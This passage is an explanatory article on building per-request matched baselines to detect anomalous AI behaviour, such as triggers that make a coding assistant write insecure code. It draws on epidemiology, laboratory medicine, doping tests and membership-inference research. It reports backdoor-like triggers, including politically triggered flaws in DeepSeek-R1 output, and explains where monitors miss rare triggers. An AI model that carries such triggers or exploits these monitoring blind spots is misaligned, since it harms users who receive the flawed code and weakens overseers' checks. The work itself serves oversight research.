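# Per-request matched baselines for detecting anomalous model behavior, and the risk of overmatching

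## What is a matched baseline for a single request?

A matched baseline is a standard of comparison that an overseer builds for one particular request to an AI model, to judge whether the model's response is abnormal. Companies that run large language models often use automated oversight to look for misbehavior. The oversight system gives each response a number, the monitor score, which might measure how toxic a text is or how many security flaws a piece of code contains. To interpret the score, the overseer needs something to compare it with. This can be the population norm, which is the range of monitor scores over many ordinary requests, or a reference case, which is a response, a prediction or a record of the model's internal state that the overseer produces for that one request. A matched baseline consists of one or more reference cases that share chosen features with the request under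 review.

Matching is an old method in epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. An epidemiologist studying whether smoking causes a disease may compare each patient with healthy people of the same age and sex, so that age and sex cannot explain the difference between them. Matching on the wrong feature, which epidemiologists call overmatching, can bias the comparison or waste information. The same error can hide misbehavior in a language model.

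### One response, two standards

Suppose a company runs a coding assistant. Its security team, the overseer, scores each response by the number of security flaws a scanning program finds in the code. The team suspects that some requests contain a trigger, which is text that makes the assistant write worse code, and that a mention of a certain region may be one. The team can read the mention but can't directly see whether it changes what the assistant does. The trigger is the suspected cause, like exposure in a study of disease. The words that may act as the trigger are called the cue.

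The two standards can give different results, as an invented example shows. A customer in that region asks for a login page, and the assistant's code contains six flaws. Over the last 10,000 requests, the assistant averaged four flaws per response, and 95% of its responses had nine or fewer, so six is unremarkable by the population norm. The team then deletes the mention of the region and runs the request ten more times. These ten responses contain between one and three flaws each, with an average of two, so six looks high by comparison.

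A reference case can also show that a seemingly anomalous response is normal for its request. Another customer, who doesn't mention the region, asks the assistant to extend an old file-upload program full of unsafe database queries. The response has eleven flaws, more than in 95% of responses. But ten fresh responses to the same request have between nine and thirteen flaws each, so the task explains the high count. Differences like this, which are unrelated to the suspected cause, are called nuisance variation.

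*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, already uses a score like this one. It ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for dangerous patterns, on each project before and after a commit (a saved batch of changes) and counted the findings that appeared only afterwards. "Vibe-coded" commits, in which users leave the writing to the AI, introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits by humans alone. The scan before the commit serves as a small matched baseline, so the score doesn't attribute existing flaws to the commit.

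CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) comes close to the whole example. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, 50 coding tasks under 121 versions of a short system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's request. The versions differed in who the code was for and where, details irrelevant to the tasks. The company ran each combination five times. A second language model rated every response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable), and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also rated. DeepSeek-R1's responses were vulnerable 19% of the time with no added words and 27.2% of the time when the prompt placed the code in an industrial control system in Tibet.

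Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suspected cherry-picking because the 27.2% rate comes from one very specific scenario. Some caution is justified, since each version of the prompt yielded 250 responses. If every version had a true rate of 19%, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, and the highest of the 121 could reach about 25% by chance. If CrowdStrike chose the most striking version to report, the true effect of that prompt is probably smaller than eight points.

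### Five ways to get a reference case

The overseer of the coding assistant can get a reference case in at least five ways, which differ in what the reference case shares with the observed response.

| Way to get a reference case | What stays the same | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Edit out the suspected cue | The model, the task and the remaining words | The cue, anything else the edit removes, and chance in sampling |
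| Make a placebo edit | The model, the cue and the meaning of the request | The wording, and chance in sampling |
| Sample the same request again | The model and every word of the request | Chance in sampling |
| Ask another model | Every word of the request | The model's training, skill and habits, and chance in sampling |
| Predict the score from similar requests | The features that the prediction uses | All other features, and the error of the prediction |

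Editing out the cue is the most direct approach, because it shows what the assistant does without the suspected cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the procedure. Their system draws 30 responses to a prompt, looks for unexpected behavior, then edits the prompt and draws again. In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 explanations. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", although the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. After the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that an edit may change several variables at once, and they filter such cases out of their evaluation data. In CrowdStrike's prompts, for example, deleting "for an industrial control system based in Tibet" removes both the region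 and the information that the code will run machinery.

A placebo edit is a change that should not matter, and it measures how much a model reacts to any change at all. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions for which gender was irrelevant. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer in 14.9% of them. It changed its answer in 14.1% when a sentence was reworded by a similar amount and the gender was left alone, so most of the apparent sensitivity to gender was sensitivity to wording. A model with 70 billion parameters did show a small effect beyond rewording, changing its answer in 7.4% of questions after the gender swap and 6.0% after rewording. For the login page, the overseer would reword some other sentence and leave the region in place. The cue is still there, so the response doesn't show how the assistant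 behaves without a trigger, but it does provide a comparison for the cue edit. A drop of four flaws after deleting the region means little if a harmless rewording also changes the count by four.

Sampling the same request again works because a language model picks each next word partly at random, so one request can produce many different responses. The repeats show how much the score moves by chance. They are good at exposing a rare lapse, a response far worse than the assistant's usual answer to the same words, but poor at exposing a steady effect of the cue, because every repeat contains the cue. Repeats alone are also weak evidence about the effect of an edit. In a set of medical triage questions, Yang and colleagues found that an edit changed the answers by more than sampling chance in 14 of 24 comparisons. In 12 of those 14, the edit had no more effect than a rewording. The two tests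 used different statistics, which may explain part of the gap.

A baseline taken from another model reflects that model's own usual behavior. *CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark for flaws in code that uses cryptography, tested seven models on 450 prompts, five times each. The share of responses with at least one vulnerability ranged from 56.0% for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B to 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An overseer who used one of these two models as the baseline for the other would find a difference on most days, even with no trigger present. CrowdStrike avoided this problem by measuring how often each model wrote vulnerable code without trigger words, then comparing that rate with the same model's rate when the words were present.

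A prediction from similar requests needs no further response from any model. The overseer fits a statistical model to past requests and uses it to predict the score for, say, a login page, given its length, its programming language and the clarity of the instructions. Such features help predict the score. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) compared four levels of prompt quality across ten models. For code that mishandles errors and other exceptional conditions, the vulnerability rate rose from 23% with the best-written prompts to 59% with the worst. For failures of protection mechanisms, it rose only from 32% to 38%. A useful prediction would therefore have to account for both the quality of the prompt and the type of flaw that the task invites.

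### Thresholds and error rates

Whichever standard the overseer adopts, someone has to set a threshold, the value above which the overseer flags a response. The threshold can apply to the raw score, as in "flag anything with more than nine flaws", or to the gap between the score and the average of the reference cases. The false-alarm rate is how often the overseer flags a response when the suspected cause is absent, and the detection rate is how often it flags one when the cause is present. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

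When a trigger is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose the assistant answers 100,000 requests a day and the trigger affects 50 of them. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the team receives 40 correct flags and about 1,000 mistaken ones. A fair comparison of two baselines therefore sets both to the same false-alarm rate and compares their detection rates.

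These rates depend on four quantities. τ (tau) is the standard deviation of scores between requests, which is large when some tasks tend to produce many more flaws than others. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of scores among repeated responses to the same request. Δ (delta) is the total shift in score due to the suspected cause, and k is the number of reference cases. In the login example, k is ten, and the gap of four flaws is an estimate of Δ that includes some random error.

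### The causal diagram

Epidemiologists set out their assumptions in causal diagrams, in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The diagram for the coding assistant has four variables: the features of the request (C), the suspected cause (X), intermediate behavior on the way to the finished code (M), and the score (Y). The letters follow Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*. Arrows run from C to X and from C to Y, because the kind of job affects both whether the region comes up and how many flaws the code has. Arrows also run from X to M and from M to Y, and another runs directly from X to Y for any effect that bypasses M.

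A confounder influences both the suspected cause and the score. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease, because wealthier people buy more books and also see the dentist more often. In the coding example, suppose customers in the region mostly order software for industrial machinery, which is hard to write securely. Code written for requests that mention the region will then have more flaws, even if the mention has no effect. Comparing each of these requests with other requests for machinery software removes the false impression that the mention causes the flaws.

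A mediator is something the suspected cause changes that in turn changes the score. If the trigger makes the assistant choose an outdated software library that introduces flaws, the choice of library is a mediator. Those flaws are part of Δ, but an overseer who compared the response only with others that used the same library would subtract them.

A collider is a variable that two others both influence, and holding it fixed creates a false association between them. Bashir and colleagues give the example of gum disease, with bacteria on the teeth and a faulty immune response as its causes. If a patient has the disease despite clean teeth, a faulty immune response becomes likely, even though the two causes may be unrelated in the general population. For the coding assistant, suppose users complain either because the task was hard and the code does not run, or because the trigger made the assistant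 leave out its explanations. An overseer who examines only responses with complaints will find the trigger mostly among easy tasks, since complaints about easy tasks must have a cause other than difficulty. Responses to easy tasks have few flaws, so the trigger will look less harmful than it is.

The order of events helps distinguish a confounder from a mediator. Inoue and colleagues describe studies of exercise and health that record obesity only once, so nobody knows whether it came before the exercise or resulted from it. With a single request to a language model, the order is clear because the customer's task exists before the assistant writes anything, and the assistant chooses a library afterward. The order is less clear in a long conversation, because code the assistant wrote in an earlier turn becomes part of the next request.

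### Average effects and single flags

Knowing whether the assistant reacts to the region on average does not tell us whether this login page is anomalous. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, illustrates the difference between average and individual effects with an imaginary family of 20 people who might receive heart transplants. Ten would die with the transplant and ten without it, so its average effect is zero. Yet it would kill six people who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. We know this only because Hernán and Robins invented both outcomes for every person. A real patient either receives the transplant or does not, so the other outcome cannot be observed.

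An overseer of language models can run the login request with and without the region as often as the budget allows. Enough runs give the average effect of the cue on that request. Ordinary reruns still cannot show what this particular response would have contained without the cue, because chance also affected it. CrowdStrike similarly cautions that its result is a long-term average and does not mean that DeepSeek-R1 writes insecure code every time a trigger appears. By its figures, about 272 of 1,000 responses to the Tibet prompt would be vulnerable, compared with about 190 without the added words. If the cue never prevents a flaw, it accounts for only about 82 of the 272, or 30%, so any one vulnerable response would probably have been vulnerable without it.

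Many individual pairs can differ even when the average effect is zero. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools, reports an experiment in which language models saw either insecure code or a repaired version of it and then wrote their own code. The models that saw insecure code reproduced 287 vulnerabilities that were absent from the paired controls, but the two groups were symmetrical overall, and the experiment found no systematic effect of the insecure examples. An overseer who flagged every vulnerability absent from the paired control would still have raised 287 flags.

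Tests of the average have the opposite weakness. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model has changed since an earlier version, for instance after further training. Both versions answer the same stream of prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer between 0 and 1. A small neural network, which learns from the prompts so far, bets on how the two sets of scores will differ. It starts with a wealth of 1, and the test declares a change if that wealth reaches 20. If the versions behave alike, no betting strategy can be expected to increase the wealth, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however long the audit runs. The auditor can also set a tolerance to ignore shifts below a chosen size.

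Richter and colleagues tried the test on versions of three models whose safety training they had removed. For Llama 3, with up to 2,000 prompts per run, it detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. False alarms stayed below 5%. Both versions answer the same prompts, but the test sets a norm for the distribution of scores across the whole prompt set, not for individual answers. The researchers note that it is not designed to catch isolated changes such as backdoors, which are triggers that someone has planted in a model. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance of containing none.

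Later audits of this kind need few requests but still measure the same thing. *API-TAIL* (2026) checks whether a company that sells access to a model secretly substitutes a different one. With a few hundred requests, it detects a substitution that affects only 10% of traffic, and it met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest services tested. This can show a customer that the provider is cheating, but to judge one login page with six flaws, the overseer has to compare that count with the spread across reference cases for that page. Ten reference responses with one to three flaws each make sampling chance an unlikely explanation, and a few placebo edits would show whether the region mattered or whether any change to the request would have had the same effect.

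## When does a per-request baseline detect more than a population norm?

A per-request baseline detects more than a population norm when it removes more variation than it adds. Comparing against a reference case for the same request removes differences in difficulty between tasks, but it adds random error because the reference case is only one of many responses the assistant could have given.

### The variance rule

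Suppose that requests' typical scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation τ, and that the scores of responses to any one request are normally distributed around its typical score with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the overseer knows these quantities and that the suspected cause is absent from the reference cases.

An overseer who uses the population norm subtracts the population average from the observed score. For an ordinary response, the result varies because requests differ and because sampling involves chance, so its variance is τ² + σ². An overseer who uses k reference cases subtracts their average instead. The request's typical score is part of both numbers, so it cancels and τ disappears. The observed response still contributes a variance of σ², and the average of the reference cases contributes σ²/k. Dividing Δ by the standard deviation gives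 the shift in standard units:

- Against the population norm: Δ / √(τ² + σ²)
- Against k reference cases: Δ / √(σ²(1 + 1/k))

The second shift is larger when k exceeds σ²/τ². The rule doesn't depend on Δ, so the overseer can apply it without knowing how much harm a trigger does.

To allow 1% false alarms, the overseer sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the expected score. The detection rate is the share of a standard normal distribution above 2.33 minus the shift. Take σ = 1 and τ = 3, which roughly fit the coding assistant. With an average of four flaws, these values imply that about 95% of responses have nine or fewer. If the trigger adds three flaws, the shift against the norm is 0.95 standard deviations, and the overseer detects about 8% of affected responses. Using one reference case raises the shift to 2.12 and the detection rate to 42%, and using four raises them to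 2.68 and 64%. Even an unlimited number would give only 75%, because the observed response still varies by chance.

The login page from the earlier example shows the same effect on a single flag. Its six flaws are 0.6 standard deviations above the population average of four, but 3.8 standard deviations above the average of two for ten reference cases.

Suppose all customers ask for much the same kind of page, so that τ is only 0.5. The population norm then detects 64% of affected responses, while a baseline built from one reference case still detects 42%. Because σ²/τ² is 4, the per-request baseline detects as much as the norm with four reference cases, and detects more with any larger number.

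These rates are averages, and the population norm's performance varies widely between requests. With τ = 3, its threshold is 7.4 flaws above the population average. On a request of average difficulty, a response with three extra flaws crosses that threshold less than once in 100,000. On a request whose typical score is six flaws above average, the norm catches 95% of affected responses but also flags 9% of ordinary ones. The norm therefore detects misbehavior almost only on requests that already produce many flaws. Reference cases give the same detection and false-alarm rates on every request if σ and Δ are constant.

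Real scores will not fit this model exactly, because flaw counts cannot fall below zero and an open-ended request probably has a larger σ than a one-line fix. If the reference cases also contain the suspected cause, part of Δ cancels along with τ.

### Partial pooling

An overseer doesn't have to choose between the two standards. Partial pooling combines them, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. If m is the population average and r is the average of the k reference cases, the expected score for the request is

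(m/τ² + k·r/σ²) / (1/τ² + k/σ²)

Multiplying the numerator and denominator by σ² shows that the population norm counts as much as σ²/τ² reference cases. With σ = 1, it counts as a ninth of a reference case when τ = 3 and as four when τ = 0.5. The variance rule therefore means that reference cases make a better baseline than the norm once there are more than σ²/τ² of them.

The error in the expected score has variance V = 1/(1/τ² + k/σ²). Because the two precisions add, V is smaller than both τ², the error variance with the norm alone, and σ²/k, the error variance with the reference cases alone. The shift in standard units, Δ/√(σ² + V), is therefore at least as large as with the norm or the reference cases alone. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false alarm rate, with Δ = 3 and σ = 1.

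| τ | Norm alone | One reference case alone | Four reference cases alone | Norm and one reference case | Norm and four reference cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 42% | 64% | 44% | 64% |
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 64% | 55% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 42% | 64% | 66% | 69% |

Pooling the two standards helps most when they are about equally good. When τ is 1, the norm and a single reference case each detect 42%, and together they detect 55%. When τ is 3, adding the norm to four reference cases barely improves detection.

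With pooling, the false-alarm rate is 1% only on average. Pooling pulls the expected score toward the population average, so unusually difficult requests are falsely flagged more often. With τ = 0.5 and one reference case, a request whose typical score is one flaw above average has a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

*Adaptive reference ranges* (Roshan, Das and colleagues, 2025) compared pooled limits for medical measurements with limits based only on a person's own earlier results. In a simulation of 3,600 people with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, both methods had a median rate of 5.1%, but pooling gave slightly higher rates for most people. The difference arose in the early measurements, and by about the thirtieth the two methods performed alike.

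The variance rule assumes that the overseer knows σ. An overseer who has only a few reference cases must estimate σ from them and set a wider threshold to allow for the error in that estimate. In the coding example, this lowers the detection rate from 64% to about 24% with four reference cases, and from 70% to about 54% with ten. The overseer can avoid most of this loss by estimating σ from reruns of many past requests, provided that σ is similar across them. Roshan and colleagues note the objection that a fixed spread may be unrealistic for many biological markers, and their pooled model lets the spread differ between people.

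### Individuality in laboratory medicine

Doctors face the same choice when they read a blood test. They usually compare the result with a population reference interval, the range of values found in healthy people, but they could use the patient's own earlier results instead. In 1974 Eugene Harris introduced the index of individuality to help decide whether the population interval is useful. The index (σ/τ in the notation used here) is the variation within one person, including the laboratory's measurement error, divided by the variation between people.

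By a common rule of thumb, population intervals are more useful when the index is above 1.4 than when it is below 0.6. Under the variance rule, a patient's own baseline beats the population interval when the number of earlier results, k, exceeds the square of the index. One earlier result is therefore enough at an index of 0.6, whose square is 0.36, and two are just enough at 1.4, whose square is 1.96. Even a high index is a weak reason to use the population interval if the patient has a few earlier results on file.

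Petersen and colleagues (1999), in *The index of individuality is often a misinterpreted quantity characteristic*, found that the index has no effect on the share of people whom a population interval classifies as abnormal, as long as the laboratory tests one sample and the disease shifts the value by the same absolute amount. The formula for the norm agrees when the total spread is fixed, because it depends on τ and σ only through τ² + σ². With Δ = 3, the norm detects 8% whether τ = 3 and σ = 1 or τ = 1 and σ = 3, but comparison with one reference case detects 42% in the first situation and 5% in the second. A low index therefore means that personal baselines would help, but it doesn't make the population interval worse at classifying a single sample.

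Petersen and colleagues found that the index does matter when a doctor repeats an abnormal test to confirm it. If the index is very low, the second result will be close to the first and add no information. If it is high, the repeat removes false positives but also true ones. The same applies to an overseer who reruns a flagged request and compares the new response with the population norm. With τ = 3 and σ = 1, more than half of the false alarms would recur, because the task would still be difficult. With τ = 1 and σ = 3, only about 2% would recur, but the rerun would also clear nearly nine in ten of the correct flags. The overseer gains more by using the rerun as a reference case instead.

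Coşkun, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Personalized Reference Intervals in Laboratory Medicine* that three or more earlier results give robust personal reference intervals. They calculated each interval as the average of a person's earlier results, plus or minus a margin proportional to √((n+1)/n), where n is the number of results. This factor is the same as √(1 + 1/k) in the variance rule. It is 1.41 for one earlier result, 1.22 for two and 1.15 for three, and it never falls below 1. For creatinine, a marker of kidney function, the margin is 14.0% of the average with one result, 11.4% with three and just under 10% with a hundred.

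They applied the method to 27 blood measurements in 784 adults from a check-up clinic in Istanbul. How much narrower the personal interval was than the population interval varied widely by measurement. With ten earlier results, the average personal interval for basophils, a type of white blood cell, was 9% as wide as the population interval. For chloride it was about 97% as wide, so personal history would hardly have changed how a result was interpreted. The participants were in a steady state, with no known disease that affected the measurement, so the study shows how narrow the intervals are but not how much disease they would detect. Three results were enough only because the within-person variation came from a published database. An overseer who wants to use only three or four reference cases would likewise need a value for σ from another source.

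### The Athlete Biological Passport

Anti-doping authorities have used a form of partial pooling since 2008 in the Athlete Biological Passport. The passport is a record of an athlete's blood or urine markers over time, and authorities search it for changes that doping could explain. Astolfi, Crettaz von Roten and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*, describe how the blood version works.

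1. The laboratory measures the concentration of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and the percentage of reticulocytes, which are young red blood cells. It combines the two in a second marker, the OFF-score, which equals hemoglobin in grams per liter minus 60 times the square root of the reticulocyte percentage.
2. For the first sample, the authorities have no history to use, so they apply limits from the general population.
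3. After each further sample, a statistical model combines the population values with the athlete's own results and calculates new limits. These usually become narrower as results accumulate.
4. If a value falls outside limits that should contain 99% of normal values, the system reports an atypical finding. It also checks sequences of up to five values, with a stricter requirement of 99.9%.
5. An atypical finding doesn't establish doping. Experts look for other explanations, such as altitude training or illness, and the authorities declare an adverse finding only if three of them independently conclude that doping is likely.

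In the coding example, with τ = 3 and σ = 1, the threshold is 7.4 flaws above the expected score when there are no reference cases. One reference case lowers it to 3.2 and four lower it to 2.6, so most of the benefit comes from the first.

*A multivariate Bayesian learning approach for improved detection of doping in athletes* (Eleftheriou, Piper and colleagues, 2025) describes how the urine version, which tracks natural steroids such as testosterone, updates an athlete's baseline. The formula treats the population average as a fixed number of earlier samples, so the average counts for less as real samples accumulate. The model also updates its estimate of how much the athlete's values normally vary. It leaves flagged samples out of later calculations to keep doped samples out of the baseline.

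Personal limits can flag values that are ordinary in the population. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* describes an athlete with 43 valid samples. Two hemoglobin values fell outside the athlete's personal limits, but none came close to the population limits. One of the two reflected a legal blood donation. A narrow baseline is sensitive to any unusual event, not only doping. False alarms also become more likely as samples accumulate. If each of 43 samples has a 1% risk of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is about 35%.

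Changes in the volume of blood plasma, the liquid part of blood, are a common innocent cause of changes in hemoglobin concentration, because the same amount of hemoglobin becomes more dilute when plasma volume rises. Astolfi and colleagues took monthly samples from ten elite cyclists for a year and found lower hemoglobin concentrations after heavier training in the preceding five days. Total hemoglobin mass did not change significantly, and every value stayed within the cyclists' personal limits. In the variance rule, this variation in plasma volume is part of σ. A personal average can't remove it, but correcting for plasma volume at the time of the sample might.

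Krumm, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of Plasma Volume by Machine Learning*, tried such a correction on 20 elite cross-country skiers and 20 sports students. They used a machine-learning model to estimate plasma volume from the standard blood count and adjusted the limits accordingly. The original limits had produced eight atypical hemoglobin findings, six of them among the skiers. The correction explained six of the eight and created no new ones. An earlier correction, which required extra blood tests, had worked for short-term changes such as those from several days of racing, but it "did not consistently enhance" the reading of skiers' profiles over a year.

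The new correction may also remove signs of doping. It estimates plasma volume partly from hemoglobin, the marker that the limits apply to. Among women, the estimate correlated more strongly with hemoglobin (−0.69) than with directly measured plasma volume (0.39). If doping raised an athlete's hemoglobin, the model could treat part of the rise as a loss of plasma and adjust the limits to fit. The study can't show how often this would happen, because the researchers presumed that none of the participants had doped. Its results are evidence of fewer false alarms, but it didn't measure the detection rate.

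### Membership inference in language models

A direct test on language models comes from research on membership inference, where the goal is to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training on a text usually makes the model assign it a higher probability, so researchers use that probability as a score. But the score also depends on how predictable the text is, so a formulaic forum post that the model never trained on can score higher than an unusual article that it did. Here, being in the training data is the suspected cause, and predictability is the nuisance variation. The reference case is the same text's score from a model that has not trained on it.

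Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) note in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* that many methods apply one global threshold to all texts, although several studies had found large improvements from setting a separate threshold for each text. They write that without this calibration, most methods cannot distinguish predictable texts outside the model's training data from unpredictable texts in it.

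In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested how good a reference has to be. They repeated one stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs. The documents in each pair came from the same kind of source and were similar in length and predictability, and a coin flip decided which one to insert. The institute's original run used the same data in the same order, apart from the replaced passages, so its model was almost exactly what the repeated run would have produced without the inserted documents. The main comparison used 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once in training.

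The table shows how well the scores separated inserted documents from their partners. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random inserted document scores higher than a random document that was left out, so guessing would give 0.5. The row without a reference uses the best of the scores that don't need one. The other rows use the difference between the two models' scores.

| Reference | AUC | Detected at 1% false alarms, one threshold | Detected at 1% false alarms, one threshold per type of document |
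|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | 1.6% | not reported |
| The model before this training stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| A model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.2% |
| The almost exact counterpart | 0.767 | 3.8% | 16.5% |

A close reference clearly improves the ranking, as the variance rule predicts, but with a single threshold it still detects only 3.8% of the inserted documents. The effect of seeing a document once was small, at 0.0221 in average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). The gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 0.0286 among documents that neither had seen. With these two figures, the normal model predicts a detection rate of about 6%, somewhat above the observed rate.

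Much of the remaining variation came from the type of document. Most of the inserted text was scientific papers from arXiv, which also made the model better at predicting other arXiv papers. Unseen arXiv papers gained 0.0421, more than the 0.0232 that an arXiv paper gained from being in the training data. Unseen StackExchange forum posts gained only 0.0066. A single threshold has to be high enough for the arXiv papers, so it misses most of the forum posts. With separate thresholds, Banaei and colleagues detected 52% of the inserted StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of the inserted arXiv papers. Dividing each difference by an estimate of that document's random error raised the overall detection rate further, from 16.5% to 31.4%.

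Similarly, when overseeing a coding assistant, the gap that remains after subtracting a good reference case may vary more for some kinds of task than for others. Using one threshold for all gaps can then bring back part of the problem the reference case was meant to solve. But separate thresholds don't always help much. In *EL-MIA* (2025), a study of whether sensitive details appeared in a model's training data, thresholds for each type of detail performed only slightly better than a global one.

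Effects are much larger in experiments with image classifiers. In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) allowed 0.1% false alarms on a standard set of small images. A method without per-image calibration detected 23% of the training images under test, while one that compared each image's score with its scores from reference models detected 97%. The researchers had given these images wrong labels to make the classifier memorize them, so Δ was unusually large. On a harder set of images, where the classifier memorized even more, both methods detected over 99%, because a reference adds little when the shift is big enough for any threshold to catch.

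The opposite extreme is also unfavorable to per-request baselines. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that a leading method that uses reference models loses most of its advantage when developers take standard precautions against memorization. The method's scores still ranked items usefully, but it became much less reliable at identifying individual items as training data.

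Rita and colleagues also built a baseline that took less computation, using similar images scored by an early version of the same classifier. It detected 85%, most of the way from 23% to 97%. However, the similar images could not be too close to the original, because a classifier that had memorized a training image also gave near-copies higher scores, which contaminated the baseline. An overseer could likewise use similar requests to predict how a model should behave on a given request.

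Each additional reference model helps less than the last, roughly in line with the factor √(1 + 1/k). Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained language models with 140 million parameters and varied the number of references. Increasing the number from one to eight raised the AUC by 13.3%, from eight to 64 by another 7.6%, and from 128 to 256 by 0.2%.

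They also compared two methods whose difference resembles that between using reference cases alone and partial pooling. The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, relies on how the reference models score the text in question, while RMIA also compares the text with a sample of other texts. RMIA had the higher AUC with four reference models (0.643 against 0.594), and LiRA had the higher AUC with 64 (0.678 against 0.658). The parallel is imperfect, because LiRA also did better with only one or two reference models, and RMIA does not weight its two sources by their precision. Still, information from the population was most useful when references were scarce and stopped helping when they were plentiful. Rossi and colleagues similarly found an advantage in sharing estimates of variation. LiRA normally estimates the spread of scores separately for models that trained on a text and models that did not, but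 a single shared estimate was usually more accurate, especially with few reference models.

Comparing an assistant's responses to the same request cancels out the request's difficulty, just as comparing two models' scores on the same text cancels out the text's predictability. However, a model gives a fixed text the same score every time, so the random error in membership inference comes mainly from training. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, changing the order of the training data accounted for only about 12% of the variance in the effect, which is why one reference model was nearly as good as the exact counterpart. An assistant's responses to one request can vary far more, so a single response is a weaker reference. But an overseer can get more responses by rerunning the request, while a researcher in membership inference may have to train another model.

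In both fields, the reference should differ from the observed case in the suspected cause and as little else as possible. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied language models that learn from another model's feedback on their own answers. They rejected the original, untrained version as a reference because its difference from the final model reflects every training record, not only the one in question. They trained eight reference models on similar data without that record, then compared the final model's probability for each token with the highest that any of the eight gave it. Across 15 models for mathematics, medicine and programming, their method had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing method on each model. Much of that improvement came from scoring the model's fresh answers instead of fixed reference answers, since the strongest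 existing method reached 0.826 on the same fresh answers.

Evidence too weak to flag a single response can still be strong when pooled across many. With the almost exact counterpart as reference, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the model had trained on a set of documents, at a 5% false-alarm rate. With the model from before the training stage as reference, they needed 87. An overseer could pool the gaps from a dozen or more requests that mention the region, and learn that the mention affects the responses long before any one of them is clearly anomalous. But pooling reduces only random error, not bias from poor matching. When the researchers compared 13 arXiv papers the model had never seen with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

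## Which misleading differences does matching remove?

Matching can stop a confounder from distorting a comparison, but only if the investigator chooses the groups by the suspected cause instead of the outcome. An epidemiologist who pairs smokers with non-smokers of the same age prevents confounding by age. Pairing patients with healthy people of the same age doesn't prevent it, and adds a new bias that the analysis must then remove. An overseer who matches flagged responses with similar unflagged ones has the same problem.

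### Cohort and case-control studies

A cohort study starts with the exposure. For example, an epidemiologist pairs each smoker with a non-smoker of the same age and compares how many in each group fall ill.

In a case-control study, an epidemiologist collects people who have a disease (the cases), chooses people who don't (the controls), and compares how many in each group had an exposure such as smoking. Mésidor, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Use of causal inference methods in case–control studies* that cohort studies can be impractical when the disease is rare or the exposure is expensive to measure. Of the 23 case-control studies in their review, 65% used matching.

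Matching prevents confounding in a cohort study, but in a case-control study it is meant to make the estimate more precise, as Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020) explain in *Causal Diagrams*. *Analysis of matched case-control studies* (Pearce, 2016) gives the example of lung cancer, where most patients are old but controls drawn at random from the population are much younger. Comparisons between people of similar age then have few controls in the old group and few cases in the young group. Choosing controls of the same ages as the cases gives each age group a useful number of both.

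According to *Analysis of 1:1 Matched Cohort Studies and Twin Studies* (2012), cohort matching breaks the association between the confounder and the exposure, while case-control matching breaks the one between the confounder and the outcome. Smokers and non-smokers in a matched case-control study can therefore still differ in age.

Both designs have a counterpart in the oversight of a coding assistant.

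| | Epidemiology | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Smoking | A mention of the region |
| Outcome | Lung disease | A monitor score above the threshold |
| Confounder | Age | Difficulty of the task |
| Matched cohort study | Pair smokers with non-smokers of the same age, and compare how many fall ill | Pair requests that mention the region with equally difficult requests that don't, and compare the scores |
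| Matched case-control study | Pair patients with healthy people of the same age, and compare how many smoked | Pair flagged responses with unflagged responses to equally difficult requests, and compare how many of the requests mention the region |

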